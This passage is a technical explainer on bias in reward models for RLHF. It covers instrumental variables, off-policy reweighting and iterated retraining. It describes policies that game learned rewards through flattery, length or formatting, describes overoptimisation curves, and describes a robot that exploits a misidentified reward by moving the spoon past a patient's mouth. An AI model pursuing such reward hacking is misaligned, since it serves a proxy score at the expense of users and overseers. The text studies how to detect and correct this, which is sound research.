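Feedback biased least squares in the plant with one unknown number, $b=1$. In that plant, the reference signal $r(t)$ enters the input directly and is independent of the noise, so $\mathrm{Cov}(r,u)=\mathrm{Var}(r)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(r,y)=b\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$. The ratio $\mathrm{Cov}(r,y)/\mathrm{Cov}(r,u)$ is therefore exactly $b=1$ as long as the reference varies.

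The estimate is more precise when the reference varies more. With $N$ measurements and a white reference signal, the standard error is about $\sqrt{1.64/(N\,\mathrm{Var}(r))}$, where 1.64 is the variance of the noise. The table gives figures for 1,000 measurements. The last column is for the direct method with the extra noise parameter.

| Variance of reference signal | Least squares converges to | Instrument converges to | Standard error with instrument | Standard error of direct method |
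|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | −0.36 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0 | −0.43 | No estimate | Infinite | 0.11 |

When the reference is very weak, even these standard errors are too small. If the reference's variance is 0.001, the covariance in the denominator has the wrong sign in about 3% of records. When that covariance is near zero, the estimate can be very large, and either positive or negative.

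With a strong reference signal, instrumental variables can remove the bias while adding little random error. Atanasov and Ichtev (2010), in *Closed-Loop System Identification with Modifications of the Instrumental Variable Method*, simulated a plant with a true coefficient of −0.587, using 1,000 measurements per run and noise at 15% of the signal. Over 150 runs, least squares gave an average estimate of −0.638, while the basic instrumental variable method gave −0.587. Both methods' estimates varied by about 0.009 between runs, so the bias of least squares was nearly six times its random error.

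### Two-stage and indirect methods

Using only the current value of the reference wastes information, because earlier values also affect the current input through the loop. The two-stage method uses them all. The engineer first models how the input responds to the reference, which gives a predicted input $\hat u = Sr$ with no noise in it. The engineer then estimates the plant from $\hat u$ and the output, as if they came from an open loop. Writing $\tilde u$ for the rest of the input, the output is

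$$y = G\hat u + (v + G\tilde u).$$

Everything in the brackets is unrelated to $\hat u$, so the second step has no feedback bias. The method usually has higher variance, which Enqvist attributes to the extra term $G\tilde u$.

The indirect method needs to know the controller, $F$. The engineer estimates the response of the whole loop to the reference, $G_c = G/(1+GF)$, and solves for the plant:

$$G = \frac{G_c}{1-FG_c}.$$

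For the example plant, with 1,000 measurements and a reference variance of 1, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the engineer needs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument, current reference only | Reference signal | 0.040 |
| Two-stage | Reference signal | 0.025 |
| Indirect | Reference signal and controller | 0.014 |
| Direct | Right form of noise model | 0.011 |

The indirect method is biased if the engineer is wrong about the controller. If the engineer believes the controller's gain is 0.4 when it is 0.5, the estimate of $b$ converges to 1.08. The direct method is the most precise, but an engineer who wrongly assumes white noise gets an estimate of 0.75. The instrument and the two-stage method are somewhat less precise, but they are correct even when the engineer knows nothing about the controller or the noise.

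A better choice of instruments and filters can recover most of that precision. In this example, the best possible instrument would match the direct method's 0.011. Atanasov and Ichtev point out that building it requires the true plant and noise models, which the engineer is trying to estimate. In work published between 2001 and 2005, Gilson and Van den Hof approximated it by first fitting rough models and then building the instruments from them. Bias in the rough models makes the final estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Ikeda, in *Bias-compensated Least Squares Method in Closed Loop Environment*, notes that the accuracy of their methods still depends on how informative the reference signal is, and recommends a direct approach when the signal is weak.

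Reinforcement learning has used an instrument since 1996, when Bradtke and Barto published a least-squares version of temporal-difference learning. The method estimates the value of a state $s_t$, meaning the total future reward discounted by $\gamma$ per step, as $\phi_t^\top\theta$. The reward then satisfies

$$R_t = (\phi_t - \gamma\phi_{t+1})^\top\theta + \text{error}.$$

The next state is partly random, and this randomness appears both in $\phi_{t+1}$ and in the error, so ordinary regression is biased. The current features $\phi_t$ are fixed before the next state occurs, which makes them a valid instrument:

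$$\hat\theta = \Big[\sum_t\phi_t(\phi_t-\gamma\phi_{t+1})^\top\Big]^{-1}\sum_t\phi_t R_t.$$

This instrument deals only with the randomness of the next state. *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where the recorded rewards are wrong, which is closer to the problem with human judgements.

### Correcting the credit given to flattery

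In the flattery example, regression wrongly estimated that flattery raises ratings by 0.33 points per unit. A developer who recorded $w$, the random part of each dose, can use it as an instrument. The dose moves one for one with $w$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)=1$. Because $w$ is unrelated to the user's generosity and to the rating noise, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,y)=0$. The instrumental variables estimate is therefore zero, with a standard error of 0.014 after 10,000 ratings.

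If flattery did affect ratings, the instrumental variable estimate would show it. For example, if each unit of flattery raised a rating by 0.2, the estimate would converge to 0.20 with enough data, while ordinary regression would converge to 0.54.

Without a record of $w$, a developer might try the user's previous dose as an instrument. Li and colleagues explain that earlier states and actions can serve as instruments if the shocks to the system are independent over time. That condition fails here because a user's generosity persists. The previous dose already reflects that generosity, so using it as an instrument gives flattery a false effect of 1 per unit, three times the error of plain regression.

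Missing ratings can also make a valid instrument give biased estimates. Suppose users leave a rating only when the sum of their generosity and the random part of the flattery is above average. Among the ratings received, the less generous users are mostly those who got extra flattery. This makes generosity and the random part of the flattery negatively correlated, so the instrument gives −0.88 instead of zero. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (2023) reports the same problem for decision-makers who see outcomes only for the applicants they select. In its simulations, the error of two-stage least squares grew as selection became stronger. A developer should therefore try to collect judgements on a random sample of replies, including from people who wouldn't normally leave a rating.

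When users differ in taste, the instrumental variable estimate depends on how much the chatbot's behavior randomly varies for each user. Suppose each unit of flattery raises the ratings of half the users by one point and lowers the ratings of the other half by one point, so the average effect is zero. If the random variation in flattery has a variance of 4 for the first group and 1 for the second, the estimate is $(4-1)/(4+1)=0.6$. This is a correct average for the variation that took place, but it gives users who like flattery four times as much weight as those who dislike it. If the variance were the same for every user, the estimate would be zero.

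### What could serve as an instrument in RLHF?

Many companies already assign users to policy versions at random to test a new release. The assignment is independent of users' generosity, and it is relevant to any feature on which the versions differ. It usually fails exclusion, because the versions also differ in other ways that can affect ratings. Suppose the new version flatters by an extra 0.5 units and is also more accurate, and only the accuracy raises ratings, by 0.1. Using the version as an instrument for flattery gives an estimated effect of $0.1/0.5=0.2$ per unit, although the true effect is zero. Separating the effects requires at least as many independent instruments as features, so a reward model with 4,096 features would need at least 4,097 versions. Comparing versions is still a good way to find out which one users prefer overall.

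Every response involves random sampling, which can supply an instrument. The seed number is useless for this because a given seed doesn't make answers more flattering on every prompt. A better instrument is the response's flattery minus the policy's average flattery in that conversation. The developer can estimate the average by generating more responses to the same prompt, without having anyone judge them. The difference is independent of the user's past ratings even if the estimate is rough, because the extra samples are random too.

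Side-by-side comparison uses this variation automatically, so it removed the false credit without an explicit instrument. The exclusion assumption is again the weak point. If the more flattering samples also tend to be longer, and the reward model cannot represent length, the developer will attribute the effect of length to flattery.

A developer can avoid much of this confusion by randomising one feature, for example with a hidden instruction to be warmer or plainer. The instruction may have side effects, but the developer can measure them. Suppose the warm instruction adds one unit of flattery and 30 words, and raises ratings by 0.15. A separate random instruction to write more adds 60 words and no flattery, and raises ratings by 0.30. Each extra word therefore raises ratings by 0.005, so the 30 words account for the whole 0.15 and the flattery has no effect. This method corrects only for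 side effects that the developer thinks to measure.

Assigning judges at random helps by breaking the link between the text and the judge's persistent errors. If a randomly chosen stranger rates each reply, the stranger's generosity can't have influenced the flattery in it, so ordinary regression gives the right answer. Random assignment can't be an instrument for the text, because the text already exists when the judge receives it.

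Assigning judges at random also addresses the confounding that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe when people judge answers to their own prompts. In their example of medical experts, suppose that experts prefer jargon by a reward gap of 1 and everyone else dislikes it by the same amount. If experts judge 80% of the pairs that differ in jargon, a single reward function gives jargon a value of 0.57. If experts make up only 10% of users, randomly chosen users would give it −0.78. Randomising the amount of jargon in each answer wouldn't reveal this difference, because experts would still judge most of the pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for interventions of this kind in data collection, since such questions can't be settled from passively collected preferences alone. But a randomly assigned layperson may be unable to tell whether a specialised answer is correct, and the developer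 may care more about the people who ask such questions.

### Two-stage estimation with yes-or-no judgements

Two-stage least squares assumes that the output is a linear function of the input, but the Bradley-Terry model is logistic. The average of a logistic function isn't the logistic function of the average, so replacing the input with its predicted value gives the wrong answer.

An example shows how large the bias can be. Two responses differ in one feature by $d=z+h$, where $z$ is a recorded random part, equal to 1 or −1, and $h$ comes from the feedback loop and equals 2 or −2. All four combinations are equally likely. Each unit of the feature is truly worth one point of reward, but the judge's persistent error adds another $h/2$ to the reward gap between the responses.

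When $z=1$, the judge acts on a gap of 4 or −2 and picks the first response 98% or 12% of the time, respectively. A linear model would average the two gaps and correctly get 1. The two-stage method instead uses the average win rate of 55%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.20.

The control-function method keeps the actual input in the model. The developer first regresses $d$ on $z$ and saves the residual, which here equals $h$. The developer then fits a logistic model with both variables,

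$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\theta d + \rho\,h),$$

so that $\rho$ can absorb the part of the judge's error that moves with the loop.

| Method | Estimated value of the feature |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry fit | 1.70 |
| Two-stage, with predicted input | 0.20 |
| Control function | 1.00 |

The control function is exact here because the judge's error is exactly proportional to the residual. If the error also contains an unrelated part that adds or subtracts 2 at random, the estimate falls to 0.84. Wu and colleagues warn in their survey that the control function may be inconsistent in non-linear models for similar reasons, though it can be more precise than the two-stage method when its assumptions hold.

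A developer who wants to make fewer assumptions can apply the ordinary instrumental variables formula directly to the judgements, coded as 1 and 0. In the example, this gives an average increase in the win rate of 5 percentage points per extra unit of the feature. The figure is correct and is enough to decide whether the feature helps, but it isn't a reward, and it would change if the other differences between the responses became larger or smaller.

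### Published proposals

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, May 2026) recommends instruments as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score through surface features such as length and bullet points. Fokoué's instrument is a randomly assigned response template that fixes the format independently of the content. He divides the template's covariance with preference by its covariance with the response, and says this gives the effect of true quality.

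The template can't serve as an instrument for quality. If it changes only the format, it has no effect on quality, and the estimator's denominator is zero. If it changes both, it affects the judge's score through format as well as quality, which violates exclusion. Suppose a bulleted template improves quality by 0.1 units, a unit of quality is worth one point of reward, and judges add 0.3 points for the bullets themselves. The estimated value of a unit of quality is then $(0.1+0.3)/0.1=4$ instead of 1. A random template is a reasonable instrument for the effect of format if it doesn't change the content. Fokoué offers no experiment. A table in his paper also lists reward estimation under feedback loops as a use for instruments, which suits them better.

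In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) review causal methods across all stages of language model development. For alignment, they cite only one proposal that uses instrumental variables, by Xia and colleagues, which aims to remove confounding from preference data. They treat the area as a research opportunity and also suggest calculating how strong hidden confounding would have to be to overturn a result.

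Instruments have been studied for longer in online decision problems than in language models. *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression* (2023) adapts two-stage least squares to bandits. Its example is a restaurant owner who sets prices daily and uses the cost of materials as an instrument. *Causal Bandits* (2022) proves that a related algorithm is consistent and tests it on simulated and advertising-auction data. *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (2022) extends the approach to fixed records of sequential decisions. All of these methods use linear models. There appears to be no published test of instruments in large-scale RLHF, so nobody knows how much bias they would remove from a real reward model or how many extra judgements they would require.

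### When an instrument is worth using

If errors are fresh, using an instrument only wastes data. In the flattery example with equally generous users, ordinary regression already gives the correct estimate. Regression with the instrument does too, but it ignores the variation in flattery that came from past ratings, so it needs twice as many ratings to reach the same precision.

Instruments are useful when errors persist, the policy adapts to them and the developer has recorded some independent randomness. These conditions are most likely to hold in a product that learns from individual users' ratings and remembers past conversations. A developer could add random variation to a small share of replies and compare the two estimates. With 10,000 ratings of those replies, the gap between 0.33 and zero would be more than 20 standard errors, so even a small trial would be enough to tell whether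 the problem is serious.

An instrument can't remove the bias from a judge's fixed taste, because the taste is part of the effect being measured. Li and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. A delivery company sets its riders' incentives in proportion to its number of users, using its latest estimate $\hat\theta$ of how effective incentives are. Stronger incentives also lead riders to press customers for good ratings, so an incentive of $A$ inflates measured performance by $\beta A^2$. If the true effectiveness is $\theta^*$, regression gives $\theta^*+\beta\hat\theta$. The company sets new incentives using this estimate, collects new data and repeats the regression until the estimate settles at $\theta^*/(1-\beta)$. With $\theta^*=0.25$ and $\beta=0.3$, the final estimate is about 0.36. Li and colleagues call the additional error reinforcement bias.

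Using random variation in the incentive as an instrument would make the bias worse. An extra unit of incentive raises the inflation by $2\beta A$, so the instrumental-variables estimate is $\theta^*+2\beta\hat\theta$, and repeated estimation converges to 0.63. Li and colleagues' algorithms require an instrument unrelated to the measurement error, and random changes in the incentive don't meet that requirement when the incentive causes the error. The company would need a measure of performance that riders can't inflate.

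Other causal methods do address fixed tastes, but the developer has to say which tastes are mistakes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a reward model to give the same score to versions of a response that differ only in a chosen feature, such as length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead corrects an already trained reward model while it scores responses. In its experiments, corrected reward models scored five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. Policies trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt improved on both benchmarks, whereas earlier corrections tended to lower some of the benchmark scores.

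## What happens when the policy moves away from the reward model's data?

With enough exploration, a developer can get a reward model that is accurate on the policy's current responses. Training the policy then changes those responses. If the reward model is too simple to reproduce the judges' preferences everywhere, it can be inaccurate on the new responses, however many comparisons it was trained on.

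### Two best fits to the same judges

Suppose judges care only about an answer's length, and the policy writes answers of four lengths:

| Length in words | True reward | Share of the initial policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.875 | 45% |
| 150 | 1.875 | 45% |
| 250 | 1.875 | 5% |
| 350 | 0.875 | 5% |

The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for every extra 100 words. It is misspecified, because the true reward rises with length and then falls. When the initial policy supplies the comparisons, most pairs that differ in length contain a 50-word response and a 150-word response. With unlimited data, the best Bradley-Terry fit therefore adds 0.31 points per 100 words.

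The next table shows the policy that solves the usual KL-penalised objective with this estimate.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Average length | Change in learned score | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 120 words | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 171 words | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| 0.2 | 277 words | +0.49 | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | 343 words | +0.70 | −0.44 |

A strong penalty gives a slightly better policy. Weaker penalties lead to overoptimisation, and the true reward drops below its starting point. Random error does not contribute to the overoptimisation here. If the developer refitted the model to unlimited comparisons from the last policy in the table, the best fit would subtract 0.67 points per 100 words, because most of the informative pairs would then compare 250 words with 350.

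Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the general problem. Write $\ell_\theta$ for the loss on one comparison, $-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$, and $\mathcal L_\pi(\theta)$ for its average over comparisons of responses from policy $\pi$. Let $\theta^\circ$ minimise the loss for the initial policy $\pi_1$, and $\theta^*$ the loss for the current policy $\pi_i$. Then

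$$\mathcal L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ)\;\ge\;\mathcal L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*).$$

More comparisons from the initial policy bring the estimate closer to $\theta^\circ$, which is the wrong target once the policy has changed. If the reward model could represent the true reward, the true parameters would minimise the loss under both the initial and the new policy, so the two targets would coincide. The change in policy could then do harm only through random error in regions where comparisons are scarce. When the reward model can't represent the true reward, its best fit depends on the policy that supplies the data, just as the best fit of an oversimplified plant model depends on the input.

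### Measurements of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the gold reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) to study this problem. They found that the true score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For a policy that returns the best of several samples, they described the change in the true score as $d(a-bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The length example would give the same curve if lengths were normally distributed, because the average length would then shift in proportion to $d$ and the true reward is quadratic in length. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

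Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured the effect over four rounds of retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their smaller reward models had 70 million, and the gold reward model that supplied the judgements had seven billion. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. They set $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The experiment is therefore a stress test, and a stronger penalty would keep a developer's policy well below the divergence at which the gold score collapsed.

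A reward model and its judge can disagree in ways that average scores don't show, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores, after scaling each to the same mean and variance. The distributions grew more alike early in training and then separated again at high divergence in every round, fastest in the first.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

A developer can correct for the policy's movement without collecting anything new, by giving more weight to the old comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. The probability that policy $\pi$ yields a particular comparison is

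$$p(x)\,\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)\,P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x).$$

Dividing this probability for $\pi_i$ by the one for $\pi_1$ cancels the first and last factors, because neither the choice of prompt nor the judge depends on the policy. Hence

$$\mathcal L_{\pi_i}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_1}\big[w\,\ell_\theta\big],\qquad w=\frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)}.$$

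The developer needs to know the initial policy's probability for every response in the data. The initial policy must also be able to produce any response the current one produces, and the judges must not have changed.

For the last policy in the length example, a comparison of responses with 250 and 350 words gets a weight of about 15, while a comparison of responses with 50 and 150 words gets a weight of 0.00005. With unlimited data, the weighted fit gives the correct value for that policy, −0.67, without any new judgements. But 1,000 comparisons from the initial policy would include only about five of responses with 250 and 350 words, and those five would have 70% of the weight among pairs that differ in length.

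This gets much worse with real responses, because the weight is a product over every token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a comparison contains two 200-token responses, and the current policy makes each token 1.02 times as likely as the initial policy did. The weight is then $1.02^{400}$, or about 2,750. If each token is instead 0.98 times as likely, the weight is about 0.0003. A 2% difference per token can therefore give one comparison about nine million times the weight of another.

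Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that shows the cost. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no comparison has a loss above $C$, then the weighted estimate $\tilde\theta$ from $N$ comparisons satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal L_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak R_N+W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

The term $\mathfrak R_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the reward model could fit random labels. It shrinks as $N$ grows, so the whole bound goes to zero and the weighted estimate approaches the lowest loss the model can reach on the current policy's responses. But $W$ multiplies the whole bound. With the 278,496 comparisons that Ackermann and colleagues generated and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is 0.005$C$ without weights and 14$C$ with weights up to 2,750. The latter is far above the largest possible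 loss, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The usual compromise is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 keeps the full correction and its variance, while 0 removes both. Ackermann and colleagues used $\eta=0.001$ in all their main language-model experiments, which turns a weight of 2,750 into 1.008. They also replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90% of the initial policy's probability and 10% of the current one's. This caps the ratio at 10 before flattening, so no weight can exceed 1.0023 afterward. Weights can move further below 1 for comparisons that the current policy would almost never produce. For example, a ratio of $e^{-100}$ becomes a weight of 0.90.

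### Does reweighting help?

Ackermann and colleagues alternated between refitting the reward model with these weights and training the policy on 100,000 samples. After each refit, they made the current policy the reference for the KL penalty, since the new reward model should be accurate on that policy's outputs. The table shows how often a gold reward model scored the trained policy's output higher than a reference answer.

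| Task and policy | DPO | Standard RLHF | Reweighted, two stages | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
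| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The method beat standard RLHF in every row, by 9 to 28 points on summaries with three stages and by about 3 on the chatbot task. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead of the gold reward model, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Only the first row is an average over several runs, with a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 points. The extra refits increased training time by 19%.

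The weights' share of the gain is much less certain. In a separate single run on summaries, standard training scored 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Nearly two-thirds of the three-stage gain therefore appeared without reweighting. Changing the exponent had no consistent effect, with values of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 giving 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. Ackermann and colleagues didn't report a run that refitted the reward model with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the reweighting.

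A toy experiment in the same paper tests the theory more directly. The policy chose points on a plane, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to represent those peaks. With unflattened weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while standard training stalled. For text, however, the weights have to be flattened so much that the theorem no longer applies.

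### Asking the judges again

The alternative is to collect comparisons from the new policy. In the length example, the last policy produces pairs of 250 and 350 words 15 times as often as the initial one, so each new judgement does far more to correct the slope.

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced deep reinforcement learning from human comparisons and tested whether it mattered that they kept collecting comparisons during training. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start instead, the agents often did badly. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. In 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used repeated rounds of collection for a chat assistant, with new models about once a week. Wolf and colleagues recount that the Anthropic team's reward models had been unreliable at high scores, where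 data were scarce, and that the team restarted the policy from its supervised version each time.

Neither project established what a developer should carry from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues compared the options, using judgements on 1,000 prompts per round and usually eight runs per method.

| What carries over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything was best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
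| Reward models | Newest only, averaged scores, lowest score, or averaged parameters | Little difference with 70 million parameters |
| Policy | Restart, continue, or start part of the way back | Restarting was most robust |

Every method improved on a single round, but most gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering from early mistakes, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, partly because long training had left them with little variety. Starting each round part of the way back towards the original policy gave steady improvement but didn't fix the runs that had gone most wrong. With a larger reward model of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores of all rounds' models, or taking the lowest score, gave results by round four that were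 close to those from pooling the data.

### Why retraining can go round in circles

The length example shows why the newest comparisons alone may not be enough. Suppose the developer restarts the policy each round with $\beta=0.1$ and fits the reward model only to the latest comparisons. The first fit rewards length, and the policy writes long answers. The second fit penalises length, and the policy almost always writes 50 words, which lowers the true reward from 0.93 to 0.88. The third fit rewards length again, and from then on the policy alternates between 350 and 50 words.

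If the developer instead pools equal amounts of data from the first two rounds, the slope is 0.17 and the true reward is 1.18. That reward is still lower than the untrained policy's 1.375, but pooling prevents the swing to the other extreme.

Wolf and colleagues relate repeated retraining to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are later fitted to. A reward model is stable here if refitting it on responses from the policy it produced gives the same model. In the example, a slope of about 0.05 is stable, and its policy scores 1.44. Retraining overshoots this slope because at $\beta=0.1$ a small change in slope changes the policy greatly. Convergence theorems require that changes in the model affect the data only weakly, and Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition.

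The newest data can be enough if the policy moves in smaller steps. Suppose the developer keeps the long-winded policy, moves the KL reference to it and trains it on the second fit with $\beta=0.5$. The true reward then rises from 0.93 to 1.16, because the policy stays where the new slope is roughly right. A restarted policy covers the whole distance again, so it needs a reward model that is accurate all the way. Wolf and colleagues compared ways of combining data only with restarted policies, the setting that most favours keeping old comparisons.

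### Low test error is not enough

Stopping data collection once the reward model predicts held-out comparisons well can fail badly, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons of robot behaviour, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

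| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's face from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, rather than a smaller distance. Both shrink as the spoon approaches the mouth, but once the spoon passes it, the signed difference keeps falling while the distance grows. The robot therefore carried the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head. The learned reward gave this policy 277 points on average and the successful policy 124, so the failure wasn't due to poor reinforcement learning.

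The test comparisons came from the same source as the training comparisons and rarely showed a spoon behind a head. Higher test accuracy sometimes came with a worse policy. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting new judgements repeatedly during training, but the same problem can recur in each round if the developer tests the new reward model only on the responses it was trained on. An informative test uses responses from a policy that has already optimised the new reward.

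### Updating without new human labels

Fresh judgements cost money, so several recent methods try to keep the reward model up to date without them. These methods are limited because, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out, sampling from a policy can't create information about what people prefer. Any new information has to come from an assumption or from information already in another model.

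Better use of existing labels can still help. In the same paper, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with DPO directly on a fixed set of comparisons won 49.7% of the time against reference summaries. Fitting a reward model to the same comparisons, using it to rank fresh samples and training on those rankings raised the win rate to 56.1%. The paper's favoured explanation is that judging is easier to learn than writing, so a reward model learns more from limited data. A method can therefore raise scores without new labels or any new information about the judges.

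In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) get new preference labels by assuming that a policy writes better after an update than before it. They train the policy on the reward model's rankings, have the old and new versions answer the same prompts, and label the new version's answer as better. They drop a pair if the reward model scores the new answer more than one standard deviation lower than the old one.

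An eight-billion-parameter Llama model reached a length-adjusted score of 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after two policy updates with one reward model update between them. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model gave 47.2%. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 84.7% to 87.0% after two updates, almost entirely because it improved on reasoning questions. The updated reward model also worked better for training a different policy, a Mistral model, whose score rose from 42.0% to 46.8%.

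The assumption fails when the reward model most needs correcting. In the length example, training with $\beta=0.1$ makes answers longer and worse. Labelling them as better would steepen the slope and make the next policy worse still. When Shi and colleagues split their prompts into four smaller rounds, the policy's score rose from 34.7% to 44.9% over three rounds and then fell to 40.3%. Their stopping rule requires the new policy to beat the old one on 60% of prompts, and it detected the decline because the new policy won on only 57.7%. But the reward model's scores determine which policy wins, so training would continue if the reward model overrated the new answers enough.

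*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as an additional input. These are the numbers the policy computes internally while processing a response. The labels add no new information because they come from the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response counts as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. Each update takes little compute because it changes only a small part of the reward model. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 scores for an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy.

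| Reward model | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% |
| Updated on its own labels, without hidden states | 31.0% |
| Hidden states, not updated | 24.4% |
| Updated, with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| Updated, with hidden states | 34.5% |

The noise result is good evidence that the hidden states contain useful information, perhaps about quality, that the policy learned in earlier training. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, though an AI model labelled those comparisons. On a summarisation task, updating on self-made labels without hidden states lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while the full method raised it to 81.6%.

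**Grading against an expected score.** *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the least outside information of the three methods, because only the text of the policy's responses is new. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. A second output of the reward model estimates the average score for that prompt. Responses well above this estimate count as good and those well below it as bad, and training pushes the two groups further apart.

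The accuracy gains are correspondingly small. Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and to 77.3% with a stronger one, compared with 76.4% from further training on old labelled data. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as Huang and colleagues do, gave 76.0% and 76.1%. Dividing responses at the group's actual average instead of a learned estimate reduced accuracy to about 69%. Freezing the stronger policy during the process gave 76.5% instead of 77.3%, so its movement supplied some useful variety. A new policy trained on the improved reward model scored 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 51.7%.

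Self-made labels can make a reward model more consistent in applying what it already knows. They can't reverse a confident mistake. The reward model in the length example would mark every longer answer as good and every shorter one as bad, and would become surer of its error with each update. (Policies that grade themselves raise further problems.)

### Should developers keep the old comparisons?

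The evidence favours keeping older comparisons. Pooling all the data worked best in Wolf and colleagues' comparison. Shi and colleagues found that combining older comparisons with comparisons between successive policies produced a better policy than using either alone. Leaving out the newer comparisons lowered the policy's AlpacaEval 2.0 score by 6.3 points. They suggest that the older data keep the reward model from forgetting what it had learned, although the older labels in their study came from the original reward model, not from people.

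Most of the benefit of pooling in Wolf and colleagues' experiment probably came from having more comparisons. By the fourth round, pooling used four times as many as the newest round alone. When they sampled from all rounds but kept the total constant, pooling was only slightly better than using the newest data alone. Old comparisons are worth using mainly because they need no new labeling, and they don't replace new ones. They also add no bias if the reward model can represent the judges' preferences. If it can't, the developer can give them less weight, which matters most when the policy continues training from where it stopped and will not return to its earlier style.

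A developer can choose that weight by trying several values, briefly training a policy on each resulting reward model and asking judges to compare the outputs. This takes more work than checking predictions on held-out comparisons, but the feeding robot would have passed that simpler check. The simpler check would also favour the wrong reward model wherever judges' errors persist and the policy has adapted to them.

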